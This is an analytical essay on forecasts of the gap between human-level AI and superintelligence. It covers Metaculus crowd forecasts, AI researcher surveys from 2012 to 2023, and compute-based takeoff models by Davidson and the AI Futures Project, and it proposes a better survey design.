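For weak AGI, the estimate below assumes that the first quarter of the probability falls on 23 September 2026, that the second and third quarters are spread evenly between the published dates, and that a quarter of the remaining probability falls before 8 November 2030. For the gap, it draws straight lines between the quartiles on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 to 20 months adds as much probability as going from 12 to 24. Below the lower quartile, the line runs down to about 1% at one day, close to the value Metaculus showed in July 2025.

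| When weak AGI arrives (25% each) | Time left until 8 November 2030 | Chance that the gap is short enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 23 September 2026 | 50 months | 60% | 15% |
| Then until 3 September 2027 | 38 to 50 months | 58% | 14% |
| Then until 1 November 2029 | 12 to 38 months | 47% | 12% |
| Later | Under 12 months, or none | 6% | 1% |
| **Total** | | | **42%** |

The chance of superintelligence by November 2030 is therefore about 42%, below the 50% for general AI. The least certain assumption is how much of the last quarter falls before that date, but the total is 41% if none of it does and only 47% if all of it does.

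The same curves give superintelligence a 36% chance of arriving by January 2030, where adding the medians suggested 50%. The chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2032. The long tails of late values in both forecasts cause the difference. Assuming independence also keeps superintelligence less likely than general AI at the other published dates for general AI. By March 2028 superintelligence has about a 20% chance, compared with 25% for general AI, and by October 2036 it has at most 73%, compared with 75%.

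Other assumptions about dependence give different answers. If the earliest dates for weak AGI always go with the shortest gaps, the chance of superintelligence by November 2030 rises to about 54%. That is more than the 50% for general AI, so with these curves the forecasts would conflict. With no assumption about dependence, the chance could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Whether the crowd's forecasts are consistent therefore depends partly on how the date of weak AGI is related to the length of the gap, which Metaculus didn't ask about.

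None of this affects the crowd's direct answer about takeoff speed. The filled-in curve gives a 47% chance that the gap is two years or less, whatever the dates are.

### How the forecasts moved

Changes in the crowd's forecasts over time might hint at the missing dependence. If the crowd expects a shorter gap whenever it expects weak AGI sooner, perhaps its members think that early arrival goes with a fast takeoff. The next table gives the medians at various times, with dashes for missing figures.

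| Time | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap from weak AGI to superintelligence | Forecasters on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2042 | 2057 | 7.15 or 13.5 months | – |
| November 2024 | October 2027 | – | 42.2 months | 283 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | – | – |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | 29.9 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 32.8 months | 332 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | – | – |
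| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 months | 357 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 | – | – |

Between November 2024 and July 2025, Metaculus' median date for weak AGI moved five months earlier and the gap shrank by a year. By October 2025, the date had moved later again and the gap had grown slightly. The page for Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also showed the other two medians that month. By October 2026, the date had moved slightly earlier and the gap had shrunk slightly. The date and the gap moved in the same direction all three times.

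Three changes are very few, however, and would all agree by chance one time in eight. The longer record shows the opposite pattern. Between 2022 and November 2024, the median for weak AGI moved about 15 years closer, while the gap grew from about a year or less to three and a half years.

A second question, about the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, doesn't follow the pattern either. Its median rose from 19.7 months in November 2024 to 22.4 months in October 2025. Over the same period, the gap to superintelligent AI fell from 42.2 months to under 33, and the forecast date of weak AGI hardly changed. Both gaps start at weak AGI, so much of the same news should affect both forecasts. Their opposite movements suggest that a good part of each change came from who answered.

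New forecasters can move both medians together, and the gap question gained 74 forecasters between November 2024 and October 2026. If people who expect early arrival and a short gap join both questions, both medians can fall even though nobody has changed their mind. That would show that the same people tend to hold both opinions, not that any one of them expects the gap to depend on the arrival date.

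Each month without weak AGI also pushes the median date later, even if there is no other news, because it rules out another month of early dates. This effect doesn't apply to gaps. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median for weak AGI of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the crowd had predicted in early 2020. Forecasters moved their dates later after that month passed.

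Even a single, perfectly coherent forecaster would reveal only part of her view by changing her mind. For her, the covariance between the human-level date and the gap has two parts:

Cov(H, G) = covariance of her revised means for H and G + average covariance left after the news

The first part covers the changes she expects news to cause. The second covers what she still won't know after the news, and it can have the opposite sign. For example, news that AI is easy to improve might lower her forecasts of both the date and the gap, while she still thinks that any further delay would let computing power accumulate and make takeoff faster. A crowd's medians don't measure even the first part exactly, because they aren't means and don't come from one person.

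The general AI forecast has swung by about three years, much more than its ten-month mismatch with superintelligence, which is another reason for caution. The median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026 and April 2030 again by December 2026. In October 2025, adding the medians would have put superintelligence almost three years before general AI. If the other two medians had not changed from October to December 2026, the mismatch would have shrunk to about three months.

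### Little to make the answers agree

Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn scores rather than trade, so a person who notices a mismatch between two questions can't profit by betting on one against the other. She can only add her own forecasts, which will barely move the medians. One reply to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* wrongly treated the site as a market, suggesting that it has too few traders, with too little motivation, to remove opportunities for arbitrage (making a safe profit by buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive).

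Scores are a weak incentive here as well. The gap question opened in December 2021, closes in 2150 and is scheduled to resolve in 2200, while the oracle question is scheduled to resolve in 2300. Metaculus says such dates are often only approximate and that a question resolves once its criteria are met, so an answer could come much sooner. But someone first has to create weak AGI and then superintelligence, so a forecaster who correctly expects a 60-year gap would have to wait until late this century to find out.

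If takeoff is fast, Metaculus may score the forecasts soon, but only after superintelligence exists, when a forecast of how long people had to prepare is no longer much use. Metaculus may also be unable to tell whether an AI can do *any* human task as well as the best people, and it doesn't score questions that it annuls or resolves as ambiguous. The main reason to trust the crowd on this question is its record on shorter-term questions, which are very different from forecasting a gap of years or decades after an unprecedented event.

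Some evidence of forecasters' accuracy would be available before the final score. For example, if weak AGI came in 2027 and superintelligence had not arrived by 2030, forecasters who were confident of a gap under two years would already be wrong.

Metaculus also has a tool, the "conditional pair", that could measure dependence directly. It takes two yes-or-no questions and asks how likely a yes to the second is if the answer to the first is yes, and if it is no. The first might be whether weak AGI will arrive before 2029, and the second whether superintelligence will follow it within two years. Suppose forecasters said 50% if weak AGI arrives before 2029 and 30% if it comes later. This would mean they think a fast takeoff is more likely if weak AGI arrives early, which neither the three medians nor their history can show.

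## What surveys find when they ask about the gap

The Metaculus crowd considers a gap of two years or less about as likely as not. AI researchers have been more doubtful. In four surveys between 2012 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would become far superhuman within two years of reaching human level. Respondents estimated the gap directly, so there is no need to subtract one forecast date from another. But the results still depend on who replied, the question format and the method of combining answers.

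### A survey from 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take part in a survey, and 31% replied. Respondents estimated the chance that superhuman AI would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the chance that it would arrive within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years | Median gap on a fitted curve |
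|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 7 years |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 25 years |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| **All** | **170 of 549** | **2040** | **10%** | **75%** | **12 years** |

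The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on the AGI conference attendees, who were the most likely to reply and supplied 42% of the answers. Each of the other three groups had a median of 60% or less. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and they told everyone they invited to take the survey that the results would be used in Bostrom's book on superintelligence. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

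The last column of the table assumes that the gap follows a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve used earlier to model gaps. For all respondents together, the curve has to satisfy two equations:

Φ[(ln 2 − μ) / σ] = 0.10

Φ[(ln 30 − μ) / σ] = 0.75

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap's logarithm. The solution is μ ≈ 2.47 and σ ≈ 1.38, so the median gap, e^μ, is about 12 years.

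A simpler assumption is that superhuman AI has the same chance of arriving in each year after HLMI, if it hasn't already arrived. A 10% chance within two years then implies about 5% a year, so the cumulative chance passes 50% after about 13 years. It reaches 79% at 30 years, close to the 75% that respondents gave.

The two curves agree well, but neither is any respondent's own view. Someone who answers 10% and 75% could have a median gap anywhere between two and 30 years, because the question doesn't cover the time in between. She might think that AI will either improve itself very quickly or get stuck for two decades. The two medians may also come from different people, as with these three invented respondents:

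| Respondent | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years | Own median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | About 8 years |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | Over 30 years |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 2 years |
| **Median** | **10%** | **75%** | **About 8 years** |

The medians match the survey's and are 12 years apart, but nobody gave that pair of answers, and the middle respondent expects a gap of about eight years.

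Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average probability of superhuman AI was 19% within two years after human-level AI and 62% within 30. These averages make fast takeoff look almost twice as likely as the medians do, but make superhuman AI within 30 years look less likely.

The groups that expected HLMI sooner also tended to expect a shorter gap. As with the Metaculus medians, the same people may simply hold both opinions, without any of them thinking that the gap depends on the arrival date.

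### Surveys of AI authors from 2016 to 2023

Grace and colleagues asked about the aftermath of HLMI in all three of their surveys. In these surveys, HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than people, not just match a typical person at most jobs. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a page by the research group that runs the series, gives the wording of three questions:

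- Assuming HLMI will exist, how likely is AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and within 30 years?
- Assuming HLMI will exist, how likely is it that machine intelligence will make global technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times faster, within two years and within 30 years?
- How likely is it that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct? According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, its improvements will feed back into further progress, which could make technology advance more than ten times faster in under five years.

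Each participant answered only one of these. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vastly superhuman AI within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly superhuman AI within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
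| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Intelligence explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

One sentence in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the longer time limit as 20 years, but this seems to be a mistake, because the questionnaire, the preprint's table and the published paper all give 30.

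Only the first question measures a gap between human-level and superhuman AI. A log-normal curve through the 2023 medians for that question has a median of about 19 years. But the question counts AI as "vastly better" if it is vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A system only slightly better than people would qualify if it became cheap enough, so some respondents may have been forecasting a fall in costs.

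The gap in Grace and colleagues' survey also covers a later stretch of progress than the Metaculus gap. On Metaculus, superintelligence only has to match the best humans at every task, and AI that meets the survey's definition of HLMI is already close to that standard. Because the survey's gap starts roughly where the Metaculus gap ends, the researchers' 10% and the crowd's near-even odds could both be right.

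The second question measures the time from HLMI to an effect on technology. Its medians imply that the effect will probably come well before vastly superhuman AI, about eight years after HLMI if we assume a log-normal curve. This is coherent, since huge numbers of merely human-level AI researchers could speed up science.

The third question is about an argument that respondents could accept while still expecting AI to take years to move into most research jobs. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely.

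Respondents also disagreed about the gap itself. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the middle half of answers to the 2016 survey ranged from 1% to 25% for the probability of vastly superhuman AI within two years, and from 5% to 50% for much faster technological progress. A quarter of the researchers therefore considered a fast takeoff almost impossible, while another quarter gave it at least a 25% chance.

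The medians hardly moved in seven years. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but every median in the table stayed the same. Researchers may think the gap has little to do with when HLMI arrives, but it seems more likely that they are giving round numbers on a subject they rarely think about. In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about when HLMI would arrive, and they had probably thought even less about what would follow. The exact figure of 10% therefore probably doesn't deserve much weight.

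Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to reduce this risk, and they found no sign of a large bias when they compared participants with people who didn't reply. They also surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, so the 2023 answers are not their latest.

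### How the format of a question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. A perfectly consistent person's answers would fit the same curve of probability over time in both formats, because the formats differ only in which points on the curve respondents give.

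Grace and colleagues had found the same effect in 2016 and in their pilot studies. They found no clear evidence that either format is more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight. The fixed-years questions about HLMI used horizons of up to 40 years, which may have led respondents to think it was decades away, though nobody has established what causes the effect.

This matters for anyone who subtracts dates. Suppose researchers also forecast superhuman AI, and that they put it 22 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 44 years away in the fixed-years format. The implied gap would then depend on which answers a reader combines:

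| | Superhuman AI, fixed probabilities (22 years) | Superhuman AI, fixed years (44 years) |
|---|---|---|
| **HLMI, fixed probabilities (17 years)** | 5 years | 27 years |
| **HLMI, fixed years (34 years)** | −12 years | 10 years |

Using the same format for both dates removes the absurd results, but in this example the gap is still twice as long in one format as in the other, because changing the format doubles the time until each date. The gap would stay the same only if the change moved both dates by the same number of years.

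Asking about the gap directly avoids subtracting one forecast from another, but the answers can still depend on the question's format. Müller and Bostrom asked only for the chance of superhuman AI within fixed numbers of years after human-level AI. Grace and colleagues did the same, and varied the format only for questions about dates. If the format affects gaps as it affected dates, asking how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance would have produced shorter gaps.

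Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of other unlikely events. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to probabilities, but a few examples might still change an answer such as a 10% chance of a fast takeoff.

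A third method is to extrapolate from past progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated at the same average speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI when they asked directly and 93 years for the full automation of labour. Because these human-level dates are so far apart, the choice of question can easily affect an implied gap more than respondents' beliefs about takeoff do.

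### Recent evidence about acceleration

More recent studies have mostly asked about faster AI progress. In 2025, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts in AI or in forecasting its progress, and ten superforecasters, people with exceptional accuracy in forecasting competitions.

Their main question was about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, if a new model used twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute would have grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. That would be a threefold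 acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

These figures are relevant to the gap but don't measure it, because they depend on both when powerful AI arrives and how much it speeds up progress. One forecaster might be certain that human-level AI would triple the pace of progress within months, but see only an 8% chance of it arriving in time. Another might be certain that it will arrive in 2027, but see only an 8% chance that it will speed up progress that much. Both would answer 8%, although the first expects a fast takeoff and the second a slow one.

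Participants in the pilot also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would soon be able to do such projects. Even assuming it could, both groups thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely.

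Participants would have learned little from strong results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many already expected such results by 2027. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers raised the expert participants' median forecast above 50%, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

METR describes the results as only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one person's change of mind could move it noticeably. The forecasts may also be out of date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to three times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.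 The superforecasters' 8% now looks low, although the pilot asked about a two-year period and METR's estimate covers only one company's pace in 2026.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. Their predictions diverged after that point, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

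The interviews suggest that researchers can agree about the path to automated AI research while disagreeing about what follows, so agreement on H wouldn't imply agreement on G. They don't provide a forecast of the gap, and the sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, and chose some of the others because of their publications on self-improving AI.

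Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear opinion expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, people outside the companies may learn of human-level AI late and underestimate how long the gap was.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a date only for human-level AI. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

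Including the other 20% of futures makes the date later. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%), so it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Subtracting 2050 from an unconditional date for superintelligence would therefore add about seven years to the gap, because only the superintelligence date would account for those futures.

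### What the forecasting record says about the gap

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions of AI progress with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

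Some of the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. Todd was more optimistic than most, but in August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

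At least one forecast was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. In the scenario, takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would start later and last longer, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

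Whether forecasters who expected human-level AI too late also expected too long a gap depends on why they were wrong. For example, a forecaster in 2026 might expect human-level AI in 2040 and superhuman AI in 2050, but human-level AI arrives in 2033.

| Why human-level AI came early | H | S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Original forecast* | *2040* | *2050* | *10 years* |
| All AI progress takes half as long as she thought | 2033 | 2038 | 5 years |
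| Only the stretch up to human level was easier than she thought | 2033 | 2043 | 10 years |
| A burst of spending brought human-level AI forward, then ran out | 2033 | 2050 | 17 years |

She made the same seven-year error about H in every case, but her forecast of the gap was too long in the first case, right in the second and too short in the third.

The forecasting record isn't clear evidence about H under every definition. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and coding, but Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment so far. A milestone that requires AI to do every job depends on the slowest kind of progress, which may be close to what forecasters expected. By the time AI masters the last few jobs, it could already be far better than people at most others, and the remaining gap would be short. This unevenness, rather than researchers'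 habit of predicting milestones too late, is a reason to expect a shorter gap than they do.

The record is more relevant to METR's pilot, because a threefold acceleration before 2029 depends heavily on how soon AI can do research. If superforecasters tend to expect new abilities too late, their 8% was probably too low. Nobody can check forecasts of the gap itself this way yet, because AI has not gone from human-level to far superhuman in all areas.

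### A better questionnaire

None of these surveys shows how a respondent's expected gap depends on when human-level AI arrives. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023, and some participants probably answered both the HLMI question and the one about vastly superhuman AI. Matching their answers could show whether people who expect HLMI early also expect a short gap, but not how long a gap any one of them would expect if HLMI came in 2030 instead of 2050.

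Researchers could find out by asking the same people a few more questions, using two milestones that cover the same kind of work under the same conditions:

1. How likely is it that AI will ever match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks? If it does, which two years divide the possible arrival dates into three equally likely periods?
2. Suppose it happens in the first period. How likely is it that AI will be far better than the best experts within two years of that point? Within ten years? Ever?
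3. What are your answers for the second period, and for the third?

That makes 12 numbers. Grace and colleagues asked each participant for as many just to date four narrow tasks, so the length is manageable.

Because the periods are equally likely, averaging a respondent's three answers gives her overall chance of a fast takeoff. Two people might answer like this:

| Arrival of human-level AI | Chance of a fast takeoff, first respondent | Chance of a fast takeoff, second respondent |
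|---|---|---|
| Before 2031 | 60% | 15% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 30% |
| After 2040 | 15% | 60% |
| **Overall** | **35%** | **35%** |

Both would have answered 35% to a question like Müller and Bostrom's. But if human-level AI arrived in 2029, the first would expect a fast takeoff and the second would think it unlikely.

The researchers could then show each participant the distribution of superhuman dates that her answers imply. If it looked wrong, she could change whichever answer she trusted least. The researchers could also ask what would most likely have caused a late arrival, since a shortage of chips and a missing idea have different implications for the gap. Asking a random half of the participants for gap lengths at fixed probabilities would test whether the format matters here too. Publishing each person's answers together would let readers pool whole forecasts instead of separate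 medians.

Better questions won't make respondents good at forecasting, and those who have never thought about a late takeoff may just guess. Researchers could test respondents' skill by adding questions about gaps that will end sooner, such as the time between AI reliably completing week-long software projects and month-long ones. Within a few years, they would know who forecasts gaps well, which may not be the same people who forecast dates well.

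## Models that produce both dates together

A simulation uses assumptions about how AI research proceeds to calculate how long takeoff would last if human-level AI arrived in 2029, and how long if it arrived in 2045. Few people could readily answer both questions. Within a single run, subtracting the date of human-level AI from the date of superhuman AI gives the length of takeoff, because both dates belong to the same simulated future.

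The modeller still has to make assumptions about dependence, but they now concern the inputs. Suppose AI needs 10 units of progress to reach human level and another 5 to become superhuman. Researchers make v units of progress a year at first, and human-level AI then multiplies their pace by m. Measuring H in years from today,

H = 10 / v and G = 5 / (v × m).

The modeller thinks v is equally likely to be 2 or 1, and m is equally likely to be 5 or 1.

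| v | m | H | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 years | 0.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 2 | 1 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 5 | 10 years | 1 year | 11 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 5 years | 15 years |

If v and m are unrelated, all four rows are equally likely. If a fast pace always goes with a large multiplier, only the top and bottom rows can happen, so early human-level AI is always followed by the faster takeoff. If a fast pace always goes with a small multiplier, only the middle two rows can happen, and the faster takeoff follows late human-level AI instead. The equations, the range of each input and the 50% chance of a fast takeoff are the same in all three cases. A reader who wants to know why a model links early arrival with a fast takeoff has to check which inputs affect both periods and which ones the modeller samples jointly.

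### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model mostly covers the period before human-level AI, but later modellers kept its central quantity, effective compute (here, training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). Davidson estimated how much effective compute it would take to train AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and how much it would take to train AI that could do all of them. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer calls the ratio between these amounts the "FLOP gap" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and treats it as the model's most important parameter.

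In each period of the simulation, companies spend more on training, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so effective compute grows. AI can then do a larger share of tasks, including some of the work of improving chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster in the next period. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that this feedback could become strong because AI works much faster than people and starting millions of copies is far cheaper than training millions of employees.

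Davidson estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year. Higher spending contributed a factor of about 3.2, cheaper computing 1.3 and better algorithms 2.5. If full automation needed 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, developers would take four years to get from one to the other at that pace. They would take less time if AI helped with the work, and more if they ran out of money or chips.

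These are the probabilities that Davidson gave in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% automation | Cognitive tasks across the economy | AI R&D tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | – |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The table measures what AI could readily do. If companies kept human researchers only because they didn't trust the AI's work, Davidson would still count the research as automatable.

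Davidson's forecast of G is separate from these figures. He estimated that getting from AGI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. The simulation can run past full automation, but he didn't design it to describe that period well, so his estimate of G rests more on judgement than his other figures do. A reader who took the "50% chance of under three years" as his forecast of G would greatly underestimate his confidence in a fast takeoff.

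With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that AGI would arrive around 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and AI Futures Project reports that updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### From one scenario to many runs

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described one possible future in detail, which corresponds to a single run of a simulation. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. The story drew on two separate models, one for the date of a superhuman coder and one for the time from there to superintelligence. The second model estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened that time to account for AI's help.

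The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both with one set of equations, so the same inputs now affect the date and the gap. With every input at its median, the date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The older model ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had, which suggests its results could shift again when someone notices another omission.

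### Three stages to superintelligence

**Automating coding.** The model first estimates when an automated coder will arrive. In 2025 it did this by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete. But nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, so in August 2026 the group added two other methods, one of which uses AI companies' revenue. Its preferred method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every d months,

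months until the automated coder = d × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Reaching an uplift of 20 requires log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The full model also allows for AI speeding up its own development and for changes in computing power and staff.

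**Automating research taste.** An automated coder can write the code for any experiment immediately, but the company still has limited computing power to run experiments, so research taste matters more. The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Lifland's median estimate is that a top researcher gets four times as much as a typical one.

The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, and on how quickly that taste improves. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that it improves by three standard deviations of human researchers' taste for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. The best researcher in a thousand is about three standard deviations above average, so a year of such progress would take an AI with average taste to that researcher's level. The stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which makes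 human researchers unnecessary.

**The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research, and better AI makes research faster. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. A simplified version of the model shows which effect wins. Suppose better software multiplies effective compute by 10, with computing power and coding ability unchanged. Better taste then makes research 10^p times as productive, while the next improvement of the same proportion takes 10^q times as much research. The ratio of each doubling time to the one before is then

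b = 2^(q/p − 1)

so the doublings get faster if p is larger than q. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes ten months.

| q / p | b | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold increase) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 28 months |
| 1 | 1 | 50 months |
| 1.26 | 1.2 | 74 months |

In the top row, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 34 months, which is impossible. The full model prevents this by slowing progress as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the doublings got faster in 38% of runs, and the median case was close to the bottom row. The runs ranged from a takeoff of months to an explosion that stalled until more computing power became available.

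### Lifland's adjustments

Lifland compared the simulation's takeoff results with his own overall view:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Simulation | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Most of the rise in the three-year figure, from 43% to 60%, comes from moving slow takeoffs into the one-to-three-year range. Lifland thought AI's effects on chips and the wider economy, which the simulation leaves out, could bring superintelligence within three years even if better research taste alone didn't produce ever-faster doublings. He also expected companies with almost unlimited AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. He thought unknown flaws in the model probably make real takeoffs slower than simulated ones, but he gave more weight to the reasons to expect faster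 ones.

Kokotajlo trusted the model less for takeoff speeds than for dates. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any one input. That seems right, since developers can already compare forecasts of coding uplift with what their engineers experience, but no one has yet observed the stage that b describes.

### Combining your own dates with a model's gaps

A forecaster who trusts a model's account of takeoff but disagrees with its dates can reweight the model's runs, which keeps each date paired with its gap. She multiplies each run's old weight by her probability for the period containing the run's date, then divides by the model's probability for that period.

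Suppose a model produces five equally likely runs. It gives a 60% chance of an automated coder before 2030, 20% from 2030 to 2034 and 20% after that. The forecaster's own probabilities are 45%, 25% and 30%.

| Run | Automated coder | Takeoff | Model's weight | Forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 3 months | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 2028 | 1 year | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 2029 | 2 years | 20% | 15% |
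| 4 | 2032 | 4 years | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 2038 | 12 years | 20% | 30% |

Reweighting moves the median date from 2029 to 2032. It also lengthens the median takeoff from two years to four and lowers the chance of a takeoff of two years or less from 60% to 45%, although the forecaster expressed no opinion about takeoff.

Brendan Halstead reweighted the model's runs for his August 2026 forecast (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). His results from the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. This cut the weight of runs in which the automated coder arrived before 2030 by about a seventh, and roughly doubled the weight of those in which it arrived after 2034.

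He then adjusted the length of the takeoffs, measured from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. For each run he drew a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability, and shortened any takeoff that exceeded it. The maximum accounts for AI that designs and makes chips, which he thought would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another.

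In the five-run example, the maximum shortens run 4 to two years a quarter of the time. Run 5 becomes equally likely to last 12, 10, 5 or 2 years. The chance of a takeoff of two years or less rises from 45% to about 59%, which cancels nearly all the effect of reweighting. The minimum changes only run 1, lengthening it from three months to six months a quarter of the time.

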